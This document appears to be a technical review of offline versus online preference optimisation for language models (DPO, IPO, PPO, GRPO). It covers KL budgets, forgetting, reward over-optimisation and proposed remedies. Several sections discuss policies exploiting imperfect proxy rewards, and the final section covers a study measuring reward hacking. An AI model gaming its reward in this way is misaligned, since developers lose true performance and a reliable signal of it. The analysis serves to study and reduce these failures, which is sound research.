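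In a small experiment reported in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to answer requests about audio settings, such as "make it warmer", with a pair of coordinates. At low β, offline DPO often shifted probability to useless outputs that broke the required format. GRPO kept the format in every answer, even with no KL penalty, because any malformed answer the policy produced received the lowest reward.

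### A different loss and larger models

Tang and colleagues next replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, which never directly lowers a response's probability. Online training kept its lead on two of the three datasets they show. On Chatbot Arena the two differed little, with offline training slightly ahead at larger divergences. Training on the shuffled online pairs now did about as well as online training over the KL range this loss reached. The order of the pairs therefore mattered much more for IPO, which suggests that losses that directly lower the probability of responses are more sensitive to out-of-date data.

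Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training but did not close it. Tang and colleagues trained policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters with the same proxy preference model, and compared the 90th percentile of each method's win rates. On two of three tasks, the policies trained on shuffled online pairs moved much closer to the online ones as size increased. Policies trained on the ordinary offline data caught up more slowly. On Chatbot Arena, online and offline training performed similarly with the 3-billion-parameter policy. This comparison did not hold KL equal, and the larger models trained for fewer steps with smaller batches.

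The most useful change was keeping the offline data close to the reference model. Tang and colleagues compared four sources of pairs, all labelled by the gold model.

| Who wrote the two responses | Offline result |
|---|---|
| Original data, which resemble the reference model's output | Among the best |
| Reference model and online policy after 800 steps | Among the best; the order varies by dataset |
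| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both responses | Barely better than the reference model |

A large difference in quality between the two responses, or high quality in both, helped only when at least one response came from the reference model.

### Why pairs from the reference model help

Tang and colleagues suggest that such pairs make the data on-policy at the start of training. For DPO, a short calculation makes this exact. Suppose the reference model wrote both responses in every pair, and let $P(y)$ now be the probability that $y$ beats another response from the reference model. Before the first update, every pair has a weight of one half, so the average update is proportional to

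$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Each response is preferred with probability $P(y)$ and rejected otherwise, so its gradient has an average coefficient of $2P(y)-1$. There are two responses in a pair, and the gradient of $\log\pi$ averages zero over the policy's own responses, so the update equals

$$2\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[P(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

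The policy and the reference model are still identical at this point, so the expression equals 2β times the gradient of the policy's win rate against the reference model. An exact on-policy method with that win rate as its reward would move in the same direction. This doesn't hold for pairs from another model, and training on them can change the probabilities of responses that the policy would never write.

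Offline data matches the policy's own samples less closely as the policy moves away from the reference model. Suppose a policy produces only the best fraction $q$ of the reference model's responses, in the same relative proportions. Its KL divergence from the reference model is $\ln(1/q)$ nats, and a fraction $q$ of the reference model's responses are ones the policy could produce. The last column applies this fraction to the 100,000 continuations in the 2023 film-review data.

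| KL (nats) | Share of reference responses that resemble the policy's | Number out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 148 | 700 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 5 |

An offline method can therefore learn a lot about the policy's own responses at a KL of 3 nats, but very little at 10 nats unless the network generalises well from worse responses.

Coverage theory leads to a similar conclusion. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, then $Z$ is at least 1, so no response becomes more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely. For $R = 1$, this factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. Data from the reference model therefore always cover the optimum to some extent, but the guarantee weakens quickly as β falls and the KL budget grows. *Offline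 KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) cites this kind of bound for text generation and shows that it fails when the environment is also random.

This bound concerns only the optimal policy, whereas the theorems of Song and colleagues also allow for bad policies that fit the data. In these theorems, the shortfall of either method is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses. The constant $C$ is the global coverage measure for DPO and the smaller, local one for RLHF. If the learned rewards lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the RLHF policy stays within $2R'/\beta$ nats of the reference model, but DPO has no comparable limit.

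The HyPO experiment, which trains with DPO plus a KL penalty on fresh samples, shows how much that limit can matter in practice. The table gives summarisation results averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

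The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so DPO had diverged by at least 0.85 nats per token with the smaller model and 1.3 with the larger. Since HyPO needs no new labels, some of the benefit of on-policy sampling must come from the KL penalty alone. Song and colleagues compared only finished policies, so a DPO run stopped earlier might have come closer to HyPO.

### Reconciling the study with the film-review result

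In a 2023 experiment on film reviews, offline DPO achieved higher reward than on-policy PPO at equal KL divergence from the reference model. The preference pairs came from the reference model and the task required little divergence from it, so thousands of the stored continuations still resembled what a good policy would write.

These conditions can explain why offline data did DPO little harm, but not why DPO beat a method with fresh data. Tang and colleagues also used offline data close to the reference model, and online training still did better. The main remaining difference is that their online policies used a pairwise loss, whereas the 2023 PPO runs used a policy gradient and a value function. The most likely explanation is that, on film reviews, noisy updates hurt PPO more than out-of-date responses hurt DPO. If so, online DPO should have a better frontier than either PPO or offline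 DPO, but neither 2023 paper tested it.

### When fresh responses matter most

Tajwar and colleagues, whose team includes several of DPO's inventors, argue that on-policy data matter most when the best responses are ones that the reference model rarely writes. They tested this with artificial rewards based on length:

- In Min Length, shorter responses are better, and the best response is empty.
- In Mode Length, the best responses are close to the dataset's average length of 203, so the reference model already writes many of them.
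- Skew Length has the same goal as Min Length, but 95 per cent of the responses in the preference data are cut short, so the data differ greatly from the reference model's output.

Tajwar and colleagues first varied how fresh PPO's data were. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time and trained on them in groups of 64, so the later groups in larger batches were more out of date. With Min Length, smaller batches improved the true reward faster, and the difference was greater with Skew Length. With Mode Length, batch size hardly mattered. Reusing the same responses for up to eight gradient steps did not noticeably harm PPO on Min Length, which the researchers attribute to PPO's clipping.

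They then compared whole methods. The table also includes an artificial task with ten-token responses, where the best responses are again rare under the reference model. The figures after ± are the reported spread.

| Method | Ten-token task: reward (higher is better) | Min Length: final length (lower is better) | Skew Length: final length (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 11.8 ± 14.0 |
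| PPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 20.5 ± 25.4 | 15.8 ± 11.1 |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

On-policy DPO or IPO was best or joint best on every task. It equalled PPO on the ten-token task and did better on the two length tasks, where it finished in 0.4 hours on one GPU, compared with 4.8 and 7.3 hours for PPO. Offline DPO also reached a shorter average length than PPO on Min Length, which supports the idea that a pairwise loss can make up for out-of-date responses when the task is simple and the data are close to the reference model. On Mode Length, all the methods performed about equally.

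Film reviews probably resemble Mode Length in one respect, since the reference model often writes a positive review without further training. But Tajwar and colleagues measured reward during training and did not report KL for the length tasks. Their results show when fresh data speed up learning, but only indirectly when fresh data improve the reward at a given KL.

### Online and semi-online DPO

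*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 Meta study, tested how recent the weights used to generate responses need to be when training a larger model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and copied the latest weights to the response-generating model every $s$ steps. DPO is fully online when $s=1$ and semi-online when $s$ is 5, 10 or 100. In offline DPO, the starting model generates all the responses before training begins. The study compared these versions with GRPO, which was always on-policy.

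One task was mathematics, where the final answer was checked automatically. Each DPO pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect solution. The other task was following instructions from real users, where an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. For this task, each DPO pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates, and the last column gives scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

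| Method | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | | |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | | | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

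Offline DPO improved on the starting model, but its gains on the mathematics tests and AlpacaEval were only about half as large as online DPO's. The starting model generated the offline pairs, so this setup was close to the best case for offline training.

On mathematics, online DPO matched GRPO within statistical error. On instruction following, online DPO was 8 points ahead on AlpacaEval, while GRPO was 4 points ahead on Arena-Hard. The choice between a pairwise loss and a policy gradient thus made little consistent difference when both methods trained on fresh responses.

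Updating the generating model every $s=100$ steps was enough on mathematics. On instruction following, $s=100$ was too unstable, perhaps because 32 steps already covered all 1,000 prompts. A practical advantage of semi-online training is that many machines can generate the responses for the next $s$ steps in parallel.

The study reports test scores without KL divergences, so online DPO may have achieved its gains by diverging further. In some runs, the researchers also updated the reference model, which allows the policy to drift from its starting point. The instruction-trained policies wrote longer responses over time, partly because the reward model favoured length. To limit this, the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Whether online DPO and GRPO have the same frontier is still unknown.

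### On-policy training, KL and forgetting

Divergence matters partly because training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. They tried dozens of settings of both methods and measured forgetting on unrelated tests, including MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for coding.

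At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning kept much more of the model's earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning did. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks. Reinforcement learning also reached a given accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model, although its objective did not penalise divergence.

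Their explanation is that many policies can solve the same task. They illustrate this with a small network that is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the network initially gives "4" a probability of 0.4, "8" a probability of 0.1, and the odd digits 0.5 in total. Dropping the odd answers and keeping the proportions of the others gives 0.8 and 0.2, at a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Always answering "8" is just as accurate but has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reinforces correct answers in proportion to how often the network already gives them. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to reproduce whatever labels it is given, which may lead to the second solution.

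In this small network, divergence on the new task predicted forgetting almost regardless of the training method. A quadratic curve in KL explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71 per cent for the language models.

Shenfeld and colleagues then identified the correct labels for the digit task that required the least divergence, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on responses from a policy trained with reinforcement learning also matched that policy's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting. On-policy sampling is therefore one way to find a low-KL solution, but offline training can also find one if its data lead to it. DPO's original recipe may have some of this advantage because its pairs come from the reference model.

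The smaller divergence seems to come from training on fresh samples rather than from lowering the probability of wrong answers. A simpler on-policy method, which trained the model only on its own correct answers, also reached higher accuracy with smaller KL shifts than the offline methods.

This evidence is a limited guide to DPO and PPO. The main comparison is with supervised fine-tuning on outside labels, which can be much further from the model's own output than DPO's pairs are. The reward was a simple check of success, so the policy had no imperfect reward model to exploit. Shenfeld and colleagues also use the forward KL, with the starting model as the first argument. Two policies with the same reverse KL can have very different forward KLs, so the reverse KL, which RLHF penalises, may be less closely linked to forgetting.

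On-policy training can also cause substantial forgetting of skills the reward does not favour. In the Meta study, online DPO on user instructions raised the AlpacaEval win rate but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Training on instructions and mathematics together raised Math500 accuracy to 57.3 per cent, so forgetting depended heavily on the choice of training tasks.

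## What happens at larger KL budgets

When a policy learns from a limited set of preferences, its true reward typically rises with KL, peaks and then falls. A larger KL budget therefore helps only up to the peak. Offline DPO can pass its peak early, so a lead over PPO at 3 nats is weak evidence that DPO will still be ahead at 30 nats.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

A proxy reward partly tracks the true reward, so raising it at first raises the true reward too. Random errors in the proxy slow the gain but do not reverse it. Suppose the errors are independent of the true reward, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with a proxy reward 2 points above average then raises the true reward by 1 point on average. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that simple noise can't explain the fall in true reward they observed.

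They attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. A small example shows how such responses, though rare at first, can become most of the policy's output. Suppose 999 in 1,000 of the reference model's responses are ordinary. Their true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy scores them correctly. The other 1 in 1,000 are bad responses with a true reward of −2, but the proxy scores them at 4. The table shows the exact optimal policy for the proxy at each β.

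| β | KL (nats) | Share of bad responses | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.6% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 3% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 1.44 | 12% | 1.79 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.81 | 29% | 2.58 | 0.85 |
| 0.33 | 5.40 | 64% | 3.64 | −0.22 |

The proxy reward keeps rising as the KL budget grows, while the true reward peaks at about 1.4 nats and then falls. A better optimisation algorithm would not prevent the fall, because these policies already maximise the proxy objective exactly.

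Gao and colleagues give an example using a reward model with 12 million parameters and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses and a description of a tornado highest among 100. From the first answer to the second, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

### Curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

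Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. Let $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and let $R$ be the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Then

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The coefficient $a$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. Each method has its own values. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

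| | $d$ at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | $a/(2b)$ | $a^2/(4b)$ |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing them, so the values here are illustrative. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, best-of-N reaches its maximum gain of 1.25 at $d=2.5$ (6.25 nats), which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. With $a=0.6$ and $b=0.2$, reinforcement learning reaches its maximum gain of 1.48 at $d=e^2\approx7.39$ (54.6 nats).

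| KL (nats) | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 16 | 54.6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 | | |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 1.40 |

In this example, best-of-N is more efficient at small KL budgets, but reinforcement learning has the higher peak. The same pattern appeared in the experiments.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the reference model, because its slope there is infinite.

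For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted every size of reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly as reward models grew. The peak's position is very sensitive to $b$. Raising $b$ from 0.2 to 0.25 in the example would move the peak from 54.6 nats to 16.4 and reduce the gain from 1.48 to 1.01. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, though the larger one had less to gain because it started from a higher score.

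At the settings Gao and colleagues used, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably raise the gold score reached at a given KL. Because the penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, they ran their other PPO experiments without one and relied on PPO's clipping to slow the policy's movement. They don't know why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

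Collecting new preference labels during training should help more. If developers retrain the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals of $d$, the formula predicts an additional gain of $b\,d\ln k$. Four rounds would add about 2.05 at the peak in the example. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that the coefficients stay constant and that the distances covered in each round add up.

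### Direct preference methods also over-optimise

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and trained for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 prompts.

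Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, for all three losses. The paper plots the KL range and the peaks but gives no numbers for them. In runs with a small β, which allows more divergence, performance was often best after only a quarter of the data, then declined while KL kept rising. The researchers saved only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may have come even earlier. They found a similar pattern when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues with DPO and SLiC.

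At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model diverged much further than the larger ones, performed worse and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO its performance declined little or not at all. IPO also had a lower KL than DPO and SLiC at the same β.

The effect of size seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger policies over-optimise about as much as smaller ones. A likely explanation is that in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model. A larger policy therefore improves the implicit reward, much as a larger reward model improves the proxy in RLHF.

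The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the shape of the best-of-N formula, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but don't show which formula is right.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to the DPO loss leaving the probability of responses outside the data undetermined, a weakness Xu and colleagues also described. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The amount varied between repeated DPO runs, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well.

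Longer answers account for only part of the over-optimisation. When the researchers added a length penalty to DPO, it still over-optimised, perhaps more than without the penalty. At small KL budgets, the penalised version also had lower length-adjusted win rates than ordinary DPO.

DPO's early lead over reinforcement learning may not last. In the experiment by He and colleagues, DPO led GRPO at first, but its win rate then peaked and declined, even though the policy kept getting better at predicting annotators' choices on new pairs. GRPO's win rate was still rising at the end of the tested range. GRPO would overtake DPO if these trends continued, but the evidence that it would is indirect, and DPO was still ahead in the paper's final dialogue win rates. GRPO might also have declined with longer training or a weaker reward model, as PPO did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

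### How the amount of preference data limits the gain

The useful KL budget should depend on how many comparisons the policy or reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that combines the two. Let $K$ be the KL budget and $M$ the number of comparisons. The best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}$$

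Their argument treats every possible response as having an independent true reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability $p$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ suit any one prompt. The data reveal nothing about the remaining responses, so choosing one of those brings only an average reward. At best, a policy can pick the highest-reward response out of about $2pM$. The expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean, while the KL budget separately limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, as in the Gaussian case. The full bound is

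$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

If σ = 1 and $p=0.01$, then with 10,000 comparisons the data limit equals the KL limit at 5.3 nats, and no policy can gain more than 3.26 at any KL divergence. With a million comparisons, the two limits are equal at 9.9 nats and the maximum gain is 4.45. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by 37 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound when $K$ and $M$ are large. With $M$ comparisons, annotators can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and so rank them completely. The policy then picks the best suitable one.

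Under these assumptions, the bound covers every method that learns from the comparisons, including DPO and PPO. It explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. In this model, the ideal proxy scores each response by its average true reward given the data. A policy trained on that proxy gets, on average, exactly the true reward the proxy predicts, so it never over-optimises. Gains fall only when the proxy uses the data less well than the ideal one.

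Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The 4-billion-parameter reference model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. Their smallest training set had 600 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192.

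The peak gain was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\ln M}$. With noiseless labels, a linear fit explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance for all three proxy sizes. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, it explained about 95 to 96 per cent for the two smaller proxies. Results were similar for policy tilting, which approximates the optimal policy for the proxy by reweighting the reference model's responses by the exponential of their proxy rewards.

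The experiment provides much stronger evidence against faster growth than for the square root specifically. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variance, $\ln M$ 99.0, $\sqrt M$ 80.3 and $M$ 57.1. The first two are hard to distinguish because $\ln M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is nearly linear in $\ln M$. The number of training prompts also grew in step with $M$, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts.

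The theory suggests that the KL budget should grow with $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. The value of $p$ is unknown for a real dataset, so developers still have to find a starting point by measuring the true reward at several budgets.

The experiment tested only best-of-N and policy tilting, neither of which trains a policy. Training with PPO or DPO also increases KL through changes unrelated to reward, so a limit in nats that suits best-of-N could stop training far too early.

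### Remedies for offline training

The simplest remedy is to stop training at the peak, but the training statistics do not show where it is. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between win rate and either the loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss gives a suboptimal policy. Finding the peak requires generating responses and judging them. The same paper proposes PEPO, which uses an ensemble of models. With two or three models, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off over several epochs, while DPO's fell sharply. The paper plots win rates against training time rather than KL.

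Other methods change the DPO loss. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to keep a policy away from responses that the data cover poorly. If the reference model gives a response with probability 0.02, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of only ln 50, or 3.9 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of 49.

Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), uses a mixture of the two divergences. The chi-squared divergence alone does not meet the conditions for an f-DPO loss, but adding the KL term solves this. With $u$ again standing for a response's policy probability over its reference probability, χPO replaces DPO's implicit reward $\beta\ln u$ with

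$$\beta\,(u+\ln u)$$

To raise the implicit reward of a preferred response by 1 at β = 0.1, DPO must make the response about 22,000 times as likely, while χPO must make it only 8.8 times as likely. The difference matters less for rejected responses, because $\ln u$ dominates when $u$ is small.

Huang and colleagues prove that, unlike DPO, χPO does not need global coverage, because the amount of data it needs to match a good policy depends on how well the data cover that particular policy. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, a popular alternative, does not give the same guarantee for general language models.

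Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, instead reweight the preference pairs. Each pair's loss is multiplied by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

up to a maximum value. (The printed formula takes the larger of the weight and the limit, but the description implies the smaller.) Without the limit, and with pairs from the reference model, the weighted loss equals on average the loss on pairs from the current policy. If the preferred response has become half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the pair's weight is 0.05. Pairs that the policy would no longer write therefore lose their influence. During offline training both probabilities often fall, so the updates shrink and training gradually stops by itself.

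Nguyen and colleagues tested this method, IS-DPO, on summarisation with Llama 3.2 3B, using a gold reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the alternatives reached their best win rates after 30 to 40 per cent of the data and then declined. Only IS-DPO and χPO avoided this decline. IS-DPO settled at a KL of about 30 nats ($\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}} \approx 5.5$). At β = 0.1, IS-DPO had a higher win rate than the other methods but also used more KL, so that result alone does not show that it is more efficient.

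They also compared the methods at β = 0.05 on dialogue and general instructions. The dialogue figures are win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 71.1% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a fine-tuning loss | 81.5% | 66.5% | 5.8% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9% | 58.0% | 3.7% |
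| χPO | 81.3% | 67.2% | 6.9% |
| IS-DPO | 84.6% | 74.0% | 6.3% |

χPO did worse than DPO on dialogue, although it controlled over-optimisation on summarisation. A stronger penalty has a cost when the policy has not yet reached its peak, because it also discourages useful changes.

ε-DPO varies β from one preference pair to another. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, estimate how the current policy would rank each pair if β were slightly smaller or slightly larger. They do this by moving the policy's raw token scores a little away from the reference model's scores or towards them. If a smaller β would separate the two responses more clearly, the pair gets a smaller β, and if a larger one would, it gets a larger β. The average over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step. DPO already computes both sets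 of scores, so ε-DPO does not need to run either model again.

With Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 46.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.3 per cent for DPO. Lee and colleagues also plotted win rate against KL for Gemma 2 2B on the Helpful and Harmless data, using four values of β. ε-DPO had a higher best win rate than DPO and a better trade-off than TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training and diverged further than the other two methods. This supports adjusting β for each pair, but ε-DPO's higher peak does not show that its win rate is better than DPO's at every KL.

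IS-DPO has the most direct evidence of avoiding over-optimisation, because Nguyen and colleagues measured both gold win rate and KL. χPO has the stronger theoretical guarantee. None of these experiments included PPO, so it is unclear whether a modified form of offline DPO would match PPO at large KL budgets.

### Offline training followed by online training

Developers can also train a model with DPO and then continue with reinforcement learning. In a small study, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026) report that a large β in the first stage makes the second stage less safe, even though the policy starts closer to the reference model.

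They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at β = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. They then trained each model online on GSM8K maths questions, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the proxy and the accuracy of the final answers as the true reward. To measure reward hacking, they divided each reward by its starting value, subtracted the true reward from the proxy, and added up the positive differences over the run. The total rose with β, from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.00 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

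These runs are weak evidence that a cautious first stage causes reward hacking. With only one run for each of the three values of β, a perfect ordering would occur by chance one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 is impossible. The strength of the KL penalty in the online stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in both stages.

The measure of hacking is also fragile. The difference between proxy and true reward was mostly negative, which the study defines as no hacking, and it fell as low as −3 million in the run with the smallest β. Dividing by a starting accuracy of almost zero would produce numbers of that size.

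The proposed explanation is that a large β makes the policy's responses less varied, which leaves fewer ways to improve the policy in the online stage. But the three models had nearly identical entropy after DPO, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the paper's proof shows that entropy should rise with β. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs to test more values of β and other models. A clearer test would also keep the online penalty the same in every run and measure KL from the original reference model through both stages.
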